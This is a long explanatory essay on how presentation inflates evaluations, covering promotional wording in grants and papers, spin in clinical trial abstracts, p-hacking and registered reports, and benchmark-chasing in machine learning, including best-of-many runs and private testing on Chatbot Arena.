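The fall in the score is unsurprising, because promotional words are mostly positive and replacing them with neutral ones should lower any measure of positive sentiment. The researchers had trained SciBERT for this task on about 1,000 sentences labelled by three people, one of whom co-wrote the study. The three often disagreed, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.53. Some of the altered sentences also read oddly, such as one containing the phrase "a necessary need". No reviewer read or scored any of the versions.

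One of Peng and colleagues' own checks counts against their explanation that promotional words help by making a proposal sound more positive. Average sentiment predicted funding when the regression left out the promotional words. When both were included, the promotional words still predicted funding but sentiment no longer did. If the words worked through sentiment, sentiment should have kept some of the effect. SciBERT's scores may be too rough to show it, but the experiment doesn't explain why promotional proposals did better.

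### Hype in accepted papers

Unlike grant reviewers, reviewers of a paper can compare its claims with its results. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty*, studied 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2016 and 2021, along with their reviews. They used a language model to find the sentences in each introduction that advertised a contribution, then measured how much of the introduction those sentences took up and how many promotional words they contained. They also scored the reviewers' comments on novelty, giving 2 points for a favourable sentence, 1 for a neutral one and −1 for an unfavourable one.

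They estimated each paper's novelty from its pairs of cited journals and split the papers into thirds. Promotional wording went with better reviewer comments only in the most novel third, where the slope for the share of the introduction taken up by advertising was 0.034. The slopes in the middle and least novel thirds, 0.001 and 0.006, were not distinguishable from zero. Yang and Zhang suggest that strong wording guides reviewers towards real novelty and does little for a paper without it. In the formula, w would be positive only when M is high. Of all the results here, this one fits the honest-signal reading best.

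The evidence is still thin. The regressions explained only about 1% of the variation in reviewers' scores, and Yang and Zhang did not test whether the three slopes differed. Novelty barely correlated with promotion, at 0.05 for the space that authors gave to advertising and 0.02 for promotional words.

The sample also contains only accepted papers, so the comparison would miss any help that hype gave ordinary papers in getting past the reviewers. The introductions are the published versions, which authors may have rewritten after reading the reviews. An author whose reviewers praised the work as new might well emphasize its newness more in the final version. To check for such changes, Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their earlier preprints and found that the content about novelty had mostly stayed the same, but they compared titles, abstracts and reference lists, not introductions.

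Yang and Zhang also conclude that heavy promotion hurts papers with little novelty, but their regressions don't support this, since both slopes for the least novel third were slightly positive. Among papers of middling novelty, more promotional ones drew more disagreement between reviewers, as would happen if hype swayed some reviewers but not others.

### Wording in blinded review

Some funders hide applicants' names from reviewers to make judging fairer, which makes the text matter even more. The Gates Foundation did this in a programme that received 6,794 applications from US-based researchers between 2008 and 2017, according to the World Bank's *gender bias and getting grants*. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, found that women still received significantly lower scores. Neither their choice of topic nor measures of their earlier work explained the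 gap. MIT Sloan, Murray's business school, reported that women were 16% less likely than men to get a high score.

Kolev and colleagues attribute much of the gap between men's and women's scores to wording. Broad words appear in proposals on many topics, while narrow words appear mostly in a few. Men and women used the two kinds of words at different rates, and reviewers preferred the broader style. Broad wording isn't hype, but the result makes it more plausible that reviewers reward style, because the lower-scoring group's earlier records didn't explain their scores. However, the study didn't test different wordings of the same proposal, so broad words may have come with broader projects that reviewers had good reason to like.

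Promotional words can explain very little of any gender gap in funding. In the Novo Nordisk data, Qiu and colleagues found that these words made up 1.0% of men's text and 0.9% of women's, with no significant difference among the youngest applicants. Based on their estimate of the effect, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would raise the chance of funding by about half a percentage point.

### Citations

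Scientists also judge published papers when they decide what to cite. Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena (2019), in the *BMJ*, compared how men and women present their research. According to Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, the study showed that women used fewer positive words than men, and that papers with positive words received more citations, except in clinical journals with an impact factor below ten.

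Stavrova and colleagues then looked for the 139 promotional words in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Abstracts with one percentage point more promotional words, or about two extra words in an average abstract, received 14% more citations a year, and 9% more after controlling for journal, year, field, number of authors and several other features. Using the 14% figure, they estimated that two more promotional words would bring an average paper about 34 extra citations over 16 years. The 9% figure gives about 22, and both estimates assume that the words caused the citations.

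Abstracts with a woman as first author had 6% less promotional wording than those with a man. Men gained more from hype than women in some of the models, while the others showed no gender difference. Women did not lose citations by hyping their work.

The link between hype and citations weakened by about 0.4% a year over the three decades. At that rate, a 9% advantage would disappear in a little over twenty years. The link with news and social media mentions grew. Stavrova and colleagues wrote that the link with page views on Web of Science, a database that researchers use, also grew, but their estimates suggest that it weakened. They suspect that researchers have become more sceptical of hype and the public has not. Growing scepticism is roughly what Goodhart's law predicts for an expert audience, although people who cite papers are not the same as people who review them.

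### The missing experiment

For grants, the evidence leans towards a small advantage for promotional wording. Proposals that used more of it did better even after the researchers controlled for the applicant's record, and the wording was so weakly related to measured novelty that novelty is unlikely to explain the difference. For papers, the one study that looked at reviewers' comments leans weakly the other way. All of this evidence is correlational, so unmeasured differences in the quality of the ideas could still explain it.

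None of these researchers showed human reviewers a neutral and a promotional version of the same text. Peng and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Stavrova and colleagues all asked for causal tests, which suggests that few existed as late as 2025. Stavrova and colleagues cite studies in which expressing uncertainty lowered people's trust in science communication. But members of the public reading the news are doing a different task from panel members scoring a grant, and adding "may" to a finding is a different change from removing "groundbreaking" from a plan.

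The experiment would be simple to design but would need many reviewers. Researchers could take real proposals, cut the praise that carries no information, and randomly give each reviewer either the original or the plain version. Both versions would describe the same project, so the difference in average scores would directly estimate w. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the funding rate from 15% to 20%, researchers would need about 900 decisions on each version, though they would need fewer numerical scores.

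To also test whether promotional wording is an honest sign of merit, a second group of experts could first rate the plain versions for merit. If the promotional words then raised the scores of weak proposals as much as those of strong ones, reviewers would be rewarding the wording itself.

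## Presenting weak results as strong ones

Medical researchers have compared how experts rated abstracts of failed trials with the spin left in and with it removed. That kind of experiment is missing for promotional wording. Spin is harder to discount than hype, because someone who reads only the abstract can skip over "groundbreaking" but cannot allow for a result it omits.

### How authors turn a failed trial into a success

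In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. They should name in advance a *primary outcome*, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. They usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing.

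*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) defined spin in such trials as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that highlight a benefit although the primary outcome was not significant, or that distract the reader from that result. Some researchers who use spin may sincerely believe in the treatment, so the amount of spin does not measure dishonesty.

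Suppose researchers give 500 patients a new heart drug and 500 a placebo. Their primary outcome is the share of patients who have a heart attack, have a stroke or die within two years.

| Patients | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 0.44 |
| With diabetes | 27 of 150 (18%) | 42 of 150 (28%) | 0.04 |
| Without diabetes | 73 of 350 (21%) | 68 of 350 (19%) | 0.64 |

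The trial failed, because chance could easily produce the difference among all the patients. The authors could still write this:

> In patients with diabetes, the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths by more than a third (p = 0.04). Doctors should consider it for this high-risk group.

The figures are correct, but patients without diabetes did slightly worse on the drug than on placebo, and the researchers probably looked at other groups too. If a drug does nothing, each group has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. With ten separate groups, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Groups in a real trial overlap, so the 22% is only approximate.

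The authors also had other ways to spin the trial:

| Form of spin | What the authors could write |
|---|---|
| Stressing a secondary outcome | The drug lowered cholesterol. |
| Comparing patients with their earlier selves | Blood pressure fell in patients on the drug. (It may have fallen as much on placebo.) |
| Switching outcomes | This trial tested whether the drug lowers cholesterol. |
| Linguistic spin | The drug showed a trend towards significance. |
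| Extrapolation | The drug could protect healthy people with diabetes. |

Yavchitz and colleagues (2016) sorted 39 types of spin in systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. They asked members of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces such reviews, to rank the types found in abstracts by severity. The 122 who took part put unsupported recommendations for clinical practice first, ahead of misleading titles and selective reporting. By their ranking, the worst part of the invented abstract is its advice to doctors.

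### How often failed trials contain spin

Boutron and colleagues examined 616 trial reports from December 2006 and found 72 with a clear primary outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of these with a standard form and found spin in 18% of the titles, 37.5% of the results sections of the abstracts and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. In the main text, too, spin was less common in the results (29%) than in the conclusions (50%), where authors have more freedom because they are interpreting numbers rather than reporting them.

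Later counts of how many abstracts contain spin vary widely. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan and colleagues, 2019) found it in 57% of 93 abstracts. *Evaluation of "Spin" in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports*, also on cardiovascular trials, found it in 27% of 66. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found it in 78% of 51. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between the two cardiovascular samples, so the researchers probably read different journals or used different thresholds for spin. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) attributes the variation partly to the difficulty of telling a balanced account from a misleading one.

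Stressing a subgroup is one of the less common methods. Khan and colleagues found it in the results section of 11% of the heart abstracts, and only one of the 51 dental abstracts used it. The dental abstracts most often compared patients with their own earlier condition, which 11 of them did.

These samples contain only failed trials, so they show how authors handle disappointing results but can't be used to estimate how common spin is in the whole literature. Researchers have also begun to define spin for other kinds of study. *A Brief Overview of Spin* (metaresearch.nl, 2025) describes a framework for studies of clinical prediction models, which counts ignoring the risk that a model's reported performance is too optimistic as a form of spin. Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with benchmark scores.

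### The SPIIN trial

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested how spin affects experts in a randomised trial called SPIIN. They chose published cancer trials that had failed on their primary outcome and had spin in their abstracts' conclusions, and rewrote each abstract without it. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, who had published trials, worked on them or reviewed French national grants, to read an abstract with spin or one without.

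Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so spin raised the average rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

But the same clinicians rated the trials with spin 0.59 points less rigorous. (The abstract gives the confidence interval as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so conflicts with the p-value of 0.034. The upper end is probably a misprint for −0.05, which would centre the interval on −0.59.) The clinicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the trials and still rated the treatments more highly. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article when the abstract had spin, but their ratings of the study's importance did not differ significantly.

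SPIIN isolates the effect of presentation, because both groups read about the same trials. In the formula S = M + wP + e, its results give a positive w for judgements of how well a treatment works. It found no clear effect on judgements of importance, which are closer to what grant panels score. SPIIN also can't show how reviewers would respond, since reviewers read the whole paper and decide whether to publish it.

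Readers without medical training may be easier to sway. Boutron and colleagues' *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* reports the same kind of experiment on patients and caregivers. Spin raised their ratings of a treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points, two to three times the increase among clinicians, though these readers saw news stories instead of abstracts. PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle* describes a smaller trial in which spin also affected physiotherapists in India.

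*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found that only two examined its effect on readers.

### Reviewers who miss spin and reviewers who ask for it

Peer reviewers could remove the advantage of spin by catching it. Researchers checked whether reviewers had done so for 128 non-randomised studies of treatments published in BioMed Central's medical journals between 2011 and 2013. The most common form of spin in such studies is causal language, such as claiming that a treatment "reduced" deaths when patients were not randomly assigned to receive it.

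Reviewers found at least one example of spin in 55% of the manuscripts, and authors completely deleted 82 of the 123 examples that reviewers found. But in 76% of the papers, reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusions. For 19 papers (15%), reviewers asked the authors to add spin, and the authors did so in 11 cases.

Reviewers' requests to add spin are the most direct evidence that some evaluators want results to look better than they are. Authors mostly did what reviewers asked: they deleted two thirds of the spin that reviewers identified, and added spin in more than half of the cases where reviewers requested it. The sample includes only published papers, so it leaves out any that reviewers kept from publication because of their spin.

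Reviewers find more spin when their job includes looking for it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder, must publish a final report on every project it supports, and its reviewers and editors check that each report interprets the results fairly. According to *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, these reviewers and editors identified spin in 55 of 64 reports, and authors addressed the comments in 47 of the 55. The comparison with journals is imperfect, because authors who dislike a journal's comments can go to another journal, while PCORI's authors must submit their report to their funder.

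### Results that authors hold back

*Selective reporting* means choosing which analyses or studies to publish based on their results. Trying different analyses until a result becomes significant is called *p-hacking*. It can produce a cluster of p-values just below 0.05, which should not appear unless somebody favours results in that range.

Published papers can't show whether authors or reviewers caused such a pile. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses more than 20,000 test statistics from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts 6% of submissions. The sample, from 2013 to 2018, includes papers that editors rejected without review, papers they rejected after review, and the first and final versions of accepted papers.

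The results were already bunched around the 5% and 10% significance thresholds when authors submitted the papers. Editors and reviewers then favoured different results. Near the 10% threshold, results were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to be significant in papers that editors rejected at once than in papers they sent out for review. Near the 5% threshold, results were 5 points more likely to be significant in papers with a mildly favourable review, and 8 points more likely in papers with a strongly favourable one, than in papers the reviewer wanted to reject. With all the controls included, these last two differences were significant only at the 10% level. Overall, accepted and rejected papers had similar distributions of results, and authors barely changed their main results between the first version and the last.

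The bunching is sensitive to rounding. If an author prints an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the ratio is exactly 2, just past the 1.96 needed for significance at 5%. The ratio before rounding could have been anything from about 1.86 to 2.16. When Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for rounding, most of their tests for p-hacking in the initial submissions no longer found any. Their comparison of rejected and reviewed papers gave similar results after the adjustment. Authors also usually try higher-ranked journals first, so reviewers there may have already influenced the submissions.

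The researchers also surveyed applied microeconomists. About 30% had abandoned a study or held back a paper in the previous five years after finding no effect. About half had at least once reported only some of their outcomes or analyses, and 26% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. Brodeur and colleagues found suggestive evidence that authors hold back null results because they believe editors and reviewers want significant ones. If so, authors are adapting to what they think evaluators want, and they may overestimate how much evaluators care about significance.

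Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who followed 221 survey experiments chosen through a competition. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Since every experiment had passed the same competition, poor designs are unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps.

### Heart trials before and after registration

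Trial registration limits selective reporting by making researchers publicly declare in advance which outcomes they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

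The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials could have claimed success, which is close to the rate in the earlier trials.

Restricting the study to large trials from one funder removes some other explanations. Publication bias is unlikely to have produced the change, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. The share of trials using a placebo also hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). But the registered trials are exactly the later ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show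 a benefit, and NHLBI became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause.

The later trials were also less likely to measure an intermediate sign such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. By a rough count of the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials did so, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can change such signs more easily than it can prevent deaths. This explains some of the fall in successes, but not most of it, because among the trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

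Large, careful trials seem able to get into leading medical journals without a positive result. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covers 35 fertility trials from four such journals, and 25 of them had a non-significant primary outcome. That share rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period has only five trials, so the trend is weak evidence.

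### Papers accepted before the results exist

In a *registered report*, reviewers judge the research question and methods before the authors collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Authors then have little reason to make the result look stronger, and reviewers can't favour a positive one. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* reports that they found positive results in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

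The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Even if every study met that aim and every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of the results would be positive. Authors, reviewers or both must be selecting the results.

The gap of 52 points probably overstates the effect of selection, because authors choose their format. They may pick registered reports for hypotheses they doubt or for repeating earlier studies they distrust, and both would lower the share of positive results among registered reports. The registered reports do not seem to be worse studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports scored much better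 on rigour, about the same on novelty and no worse on any criterion. But these ratings can't show whether the hypotheses were equally likely to be true.

To avoid differences between journals, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared registered and ordinary papers within one parapsychology journal, which had begun a version of the format in the 1970s. They found what they called circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable practices.

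In preregistration, researchers file a plan, but reviewers may still see the results before deciding. It is associated with a smaller difference in the share of positive results than registered reports are. *Preregistration in practice* gives two comparisons in psychology, both of which grouped preregistered studies with registered reports. In one, 64% of results in this group were positive, against 79% in other studies. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%.

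In economics, preregistering a study without a complete analysis plan seems to do little to reduce p-hacking. GLO's *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, a summary of another paper by Brodeur and colleagues, covers 15,992 test statistics from trials in 15 leading journals. Results were distributed similarly in preregistered studies and the others, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Researchers who register a study without specifying the analysis can still choose it after seeing the data.

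### Detecting spin with language models

Reviewers often don't have time to check a paper for spin, and software could do part of the work. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) worked on outcome switching. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, a trial's declared primary outcome and a reported one, and asked whether the two matched. "Glycaemic control" matches a planned measurement of HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, but "systolic BP" does not fully match a planned outcome of "blood pressure" because it covers only one of the two readings.

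Ajdovec and colleagues used four small, openly available models and took the majority vote of the best three. On 2,496 test pairs the vote was right 90% of the time, though a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 79% of the time. Their figures imply that the models wrongly accepted about 7% of the pairs that did not match and wrongly rejected about 21% of those that did. Earlier researchers got better results with versions of BERT trained for this task, but their data contained duplicate pairs, which made the test easier. Ajdovec and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, and roughly one explanation in ten contained invented material.

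A tool for reviewers would need to do much more than this. The test assumed that the outcomes had already been extracted from the paper, and a mismatch alone is not spin, since most trials report several outcomes. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so larger ones may do better. Ajdovec and colleagues suggest that such tools could also help authors. An author could use one to remove spin from a draft, but could also use it to reword the spin until the tool stopped flagging it.

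## Competing for the top score on benchmarks

Machine learning researchers can often go back and get a better number, whereas researchers reporting a failed drug trial have to work with the numbers they got, which they can spin by presenting them favorably. Machine learning researchers decide how carefully to tune each system, how many times to run it and which tests to report, so a weak method can get the top score even if every figure in the paper is correct. *Benchmark-chasing* means choosing and presenting work to report that top score.

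### How a results table works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as the percentage of correct answers. Every team uses the same test, so researchers can report their scores beside everyone else's. They usually use a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark, and put the best scores in bold. The existing methods they compare their own with are called *baselines*, and the best result so far is called the *state of the art*, or SOTA. In this invented example, the scores are percentages.

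| Method | Film reviews | Exam questions | News topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 84.1 | 71.0 | 88.2 | 81.1 |
| Previous best | **88.0** | 76.4 | 90.1 | 84.8 |
| New method | 87.6 | **78.3** | **90.3** | **85.4** |

The new method has the highest average, by 0.6 points, so its authors could claim the state of the art. But its lead comes from one column, the exam questions. Without them, its average would be lower than the previous best method's (88.95 against 89.05). It also does slightly worse than that method on film reviews.

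### An easy test for a busy reviewer

A reviewer can check in a few seconds whether a paper beats the previous best, by looking for the bold number. Judging the paper's significance takes much longer, and the authors can always dispute the verdict. Reviewers are also short of time. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and warned that submissions were growing far faster than its capacity to review them.

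Conference organisers have said that some reviewers use the shortcut. *Reviewing Advice*, written for the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), told reviewers not to accept a paper just because its results were better, or reject one just because they weren't. The organisers said they included this because some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. *Comment 265*, an anonymous complaint about ACL reviewing, advises authors to use the latest neural models and "propose state of the art results" to get their papers accepted. The writer adds that when a paper analyses a system's errors, reviewers object that the results weren't very good.

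Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, speculated that reviewers may also accept flawed papers with strong results because conferences have a single round of review. A reviewer who rejects such a paper has no guarantee that its authors will fix the flaws or that the next reviewers will notice them, so accepting it may look like the best option.

Authors write as if the top score helps. Oh (2026), in *Position*, counted accepted papers at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share claiming state-of-the-art results in their abstracts often exceeded 30%. Performance is the most common aim stated in the most influential papers. Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *State of AI Ethics Report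 (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 2022). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that 87% of the papers in the 2021 version of their study expressed performance as a value.

None of this measures how much a top benchmark result raises reviewers' scores for papers of equal merit. Good performance is also a reasonable goal, so its popularity among highly cited papers doesn't show that anyone overvalues it. The organisers' complaint is the best evidence, because they were criticising their own reviewers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

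### Tuning one's own system harder

Before training a neural network, researchers choose dozens of settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as how much to adjust the network after each error. Good settings can improve a score as much as a new idea can. A researcher who spends three months tuning a new method, then runs the old one with its published settings, will probably find that the new method scores higher.

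Lipton and Steinhardt described a case from language modelling in which researchers had published a series of improvements and credited them to complicated new network designs. Melis and colleagues later tuned the older systems equally hard and found that the gains came from the tuning. A standard LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt connected such cases to reviewing, where technical novelty is highly valued. Better tuning of an old model is a useful finding, but it sounds like a much smaller contribution than a new architecture.

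The best-known audit of this kind concerns recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) questioned how much progress neural methods had brought to the field. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), tested neural methods from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, all published with claims of substantial progress, against the same set of simple older methods. The researchers could reproduce 12 of the neural methods. Simple methods beat 11 of these, and none of the 12 was consistently better than existing techniques. One of the simple methods was the nearest-neighbour rule, which in its plainest form recommends whatever people with similar tastes have liked.

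Critics can make the opposite mistake and tune the old methods harder than the new ones. That's a smaller worry here, since the researchers who published the neural methods had every reason to tune their own systems well.

Weak baselines can also make a field seem to progress steadily when it isn't. Suppose ten teams each publish a method that beats the same old baseline by 5%. Each gain is real, but if none of the teams compares its method with the other nine, the field may still be only 5% better off after ten papers. Lipton and Steinhardt cited a 2009 study by Armstrong and colleagues that found this pattern in search engine research, where a long run of improvements had produced little overall progress.

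### Reporting the best of many runs

A neural network usually starts from random numbers and sees its training data in random order, so the same code gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose a team trains its method ten times, and the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average score will be about right, but the best one will be higher than the method usually gets.

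The size of the error follows from the bell curve. The chance that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. The runs are independent, so the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. This is the distribution of the highest score, and its average is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that is about 0.77 points, which is enough to produce the new method's whole lead of 0.6 points in the invented table.

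| Number of runs | Average gain from reporting the best | Chance of beating one run of an equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 95% |
| 50 | 1.12 | 98% |

In the last column, a team with ten runs beats a rival with one run ten times out of eleven, because all eleven runs are equally likely to score highest. The first ten runs raise the team's top score more than twice as much as the next forty, so a team can benefit without a huge computing budget.

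Some of the difference between runs may be real, because one trained copy of a network can be better than another. A company that plans to release the better copy can fairly report its score, preferably on fresh test data. But a paper usually makes a claim about the method, and another team that trains a network with it once should expect the average score.

The top score in a public ranking tends to be inflated by luck even if every team runs its system once and reports the result honestly. A test has a limited number of questions, so some systems get lucky with them, and the system at the top is more likely than most to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

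Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck adds to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the tasks, ranked all 173 entries on it and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. The two leaders were tied at 79.2% of tasks solved, and they estimated that about 0.9 points of that was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, since the previous leader's score probably contained luck as well.

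Xu and colleagues also checked their method by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it.

Longer tests reduce this kind of luck slowly. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the 0.9-point bonus on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

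### Choosing favourable tests

Researchers can also pick the tests after seeing the results. Suppose two equally good methods each have an even chance of winning on any one of ten datasets. If researchers choose four datasets in advance, their method has a 6% chance of winning on all four. If they run all ten and then choose which four to report, their method needs to win on at least four of the ten, which has an 83% chance of happening. This is close to reporting whichever subgroup in a trial came out well. Oh reports that Roque and colleagues (2025) showed that in time series forecasting, such as predicting electricity demand, selective reporting of datasets would let researchers present the vast majority of methods as the best.

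The choice of datasets can matter even when nobody picks them selectively. Oh took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs, about 1,700 in all. He called a pair fragile if the model with the better average failed at least one of three tests:

- The gap was very small compared with how much it varied from task to task (a Cohen's d of 0.2 or less).
- The model won on 60% of the tasks or fewer.
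- Removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order.

Depending on the leaderboard, 39% to 75% of the pairs were fragile. The tests are lenient, and the new method in the invented table would pass all three. The 75% came from a forecasting benchmark that scored models by squared error, in which a few large mistakes dominate. The share fell to 62% when Oh used absolute error for the same models and datasets.

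However, most of these pairs don't include the top-ranked model. A comparison between the sixth and eleventh models counts as much as one between the first and second, so the figures measure how well leaderboards separate good models from one another, not how many published claims are wrong. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fragility was highest among the top ten models and fell as Oh included weaker ones.

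Oh also found that using more subjects from MMLU did not make the pairs less fragile. This is compatible with the calculation by Xu and colleagues, in which longer tests help by reducing the effect of luck. If one model is stronger in law and the other in chemistry, more questions can't settle which is better, because the answer depends on how many questions come from each subject.

### Testing in private before publishing

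On Chatbot Arena, which many people treat as the main ranking of chatbots, members of the public type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses and gives more credit for beating strong opponents. On the usual scale for such scores, a chatbot that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests.

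*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its language model Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs. According to its conference abstract, one provider tested 27 versions privately before publishing a model that entered in second place. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the Llama 4 model that did so well on the board was not the one Meta released to the public.

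Singh and colleagues then tried the practice themselves. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, and they acknowledged this in the paper.

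Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied correctly that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, and two equal models measured that imprecisely would differ by about 12 points on average. But this noise also gives developers a reason to enter many versions. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

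Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree strongly about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points for twenty versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model.

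The 27 versions also give less of an advantage than 27 unrelated models would, because versions of one model make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are.

Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking based on fixed tests, and compared each model with the one directly below it. Of the 394 comparisons, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no private testing, so private testing could change the verdict on only three. This is little cause for alarm, because adjacent models in a list of 395 will nearly always be close, and the order of the 200th and 201st matters little.

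Arena's argument about new votes addresses luck but not voters' tastes. A company that tests 27 versions also learns which one voters like best, and more votes won't remove that preference. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison thought voters tended to prefer features such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with quality. He was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address companies publishing only their best result.

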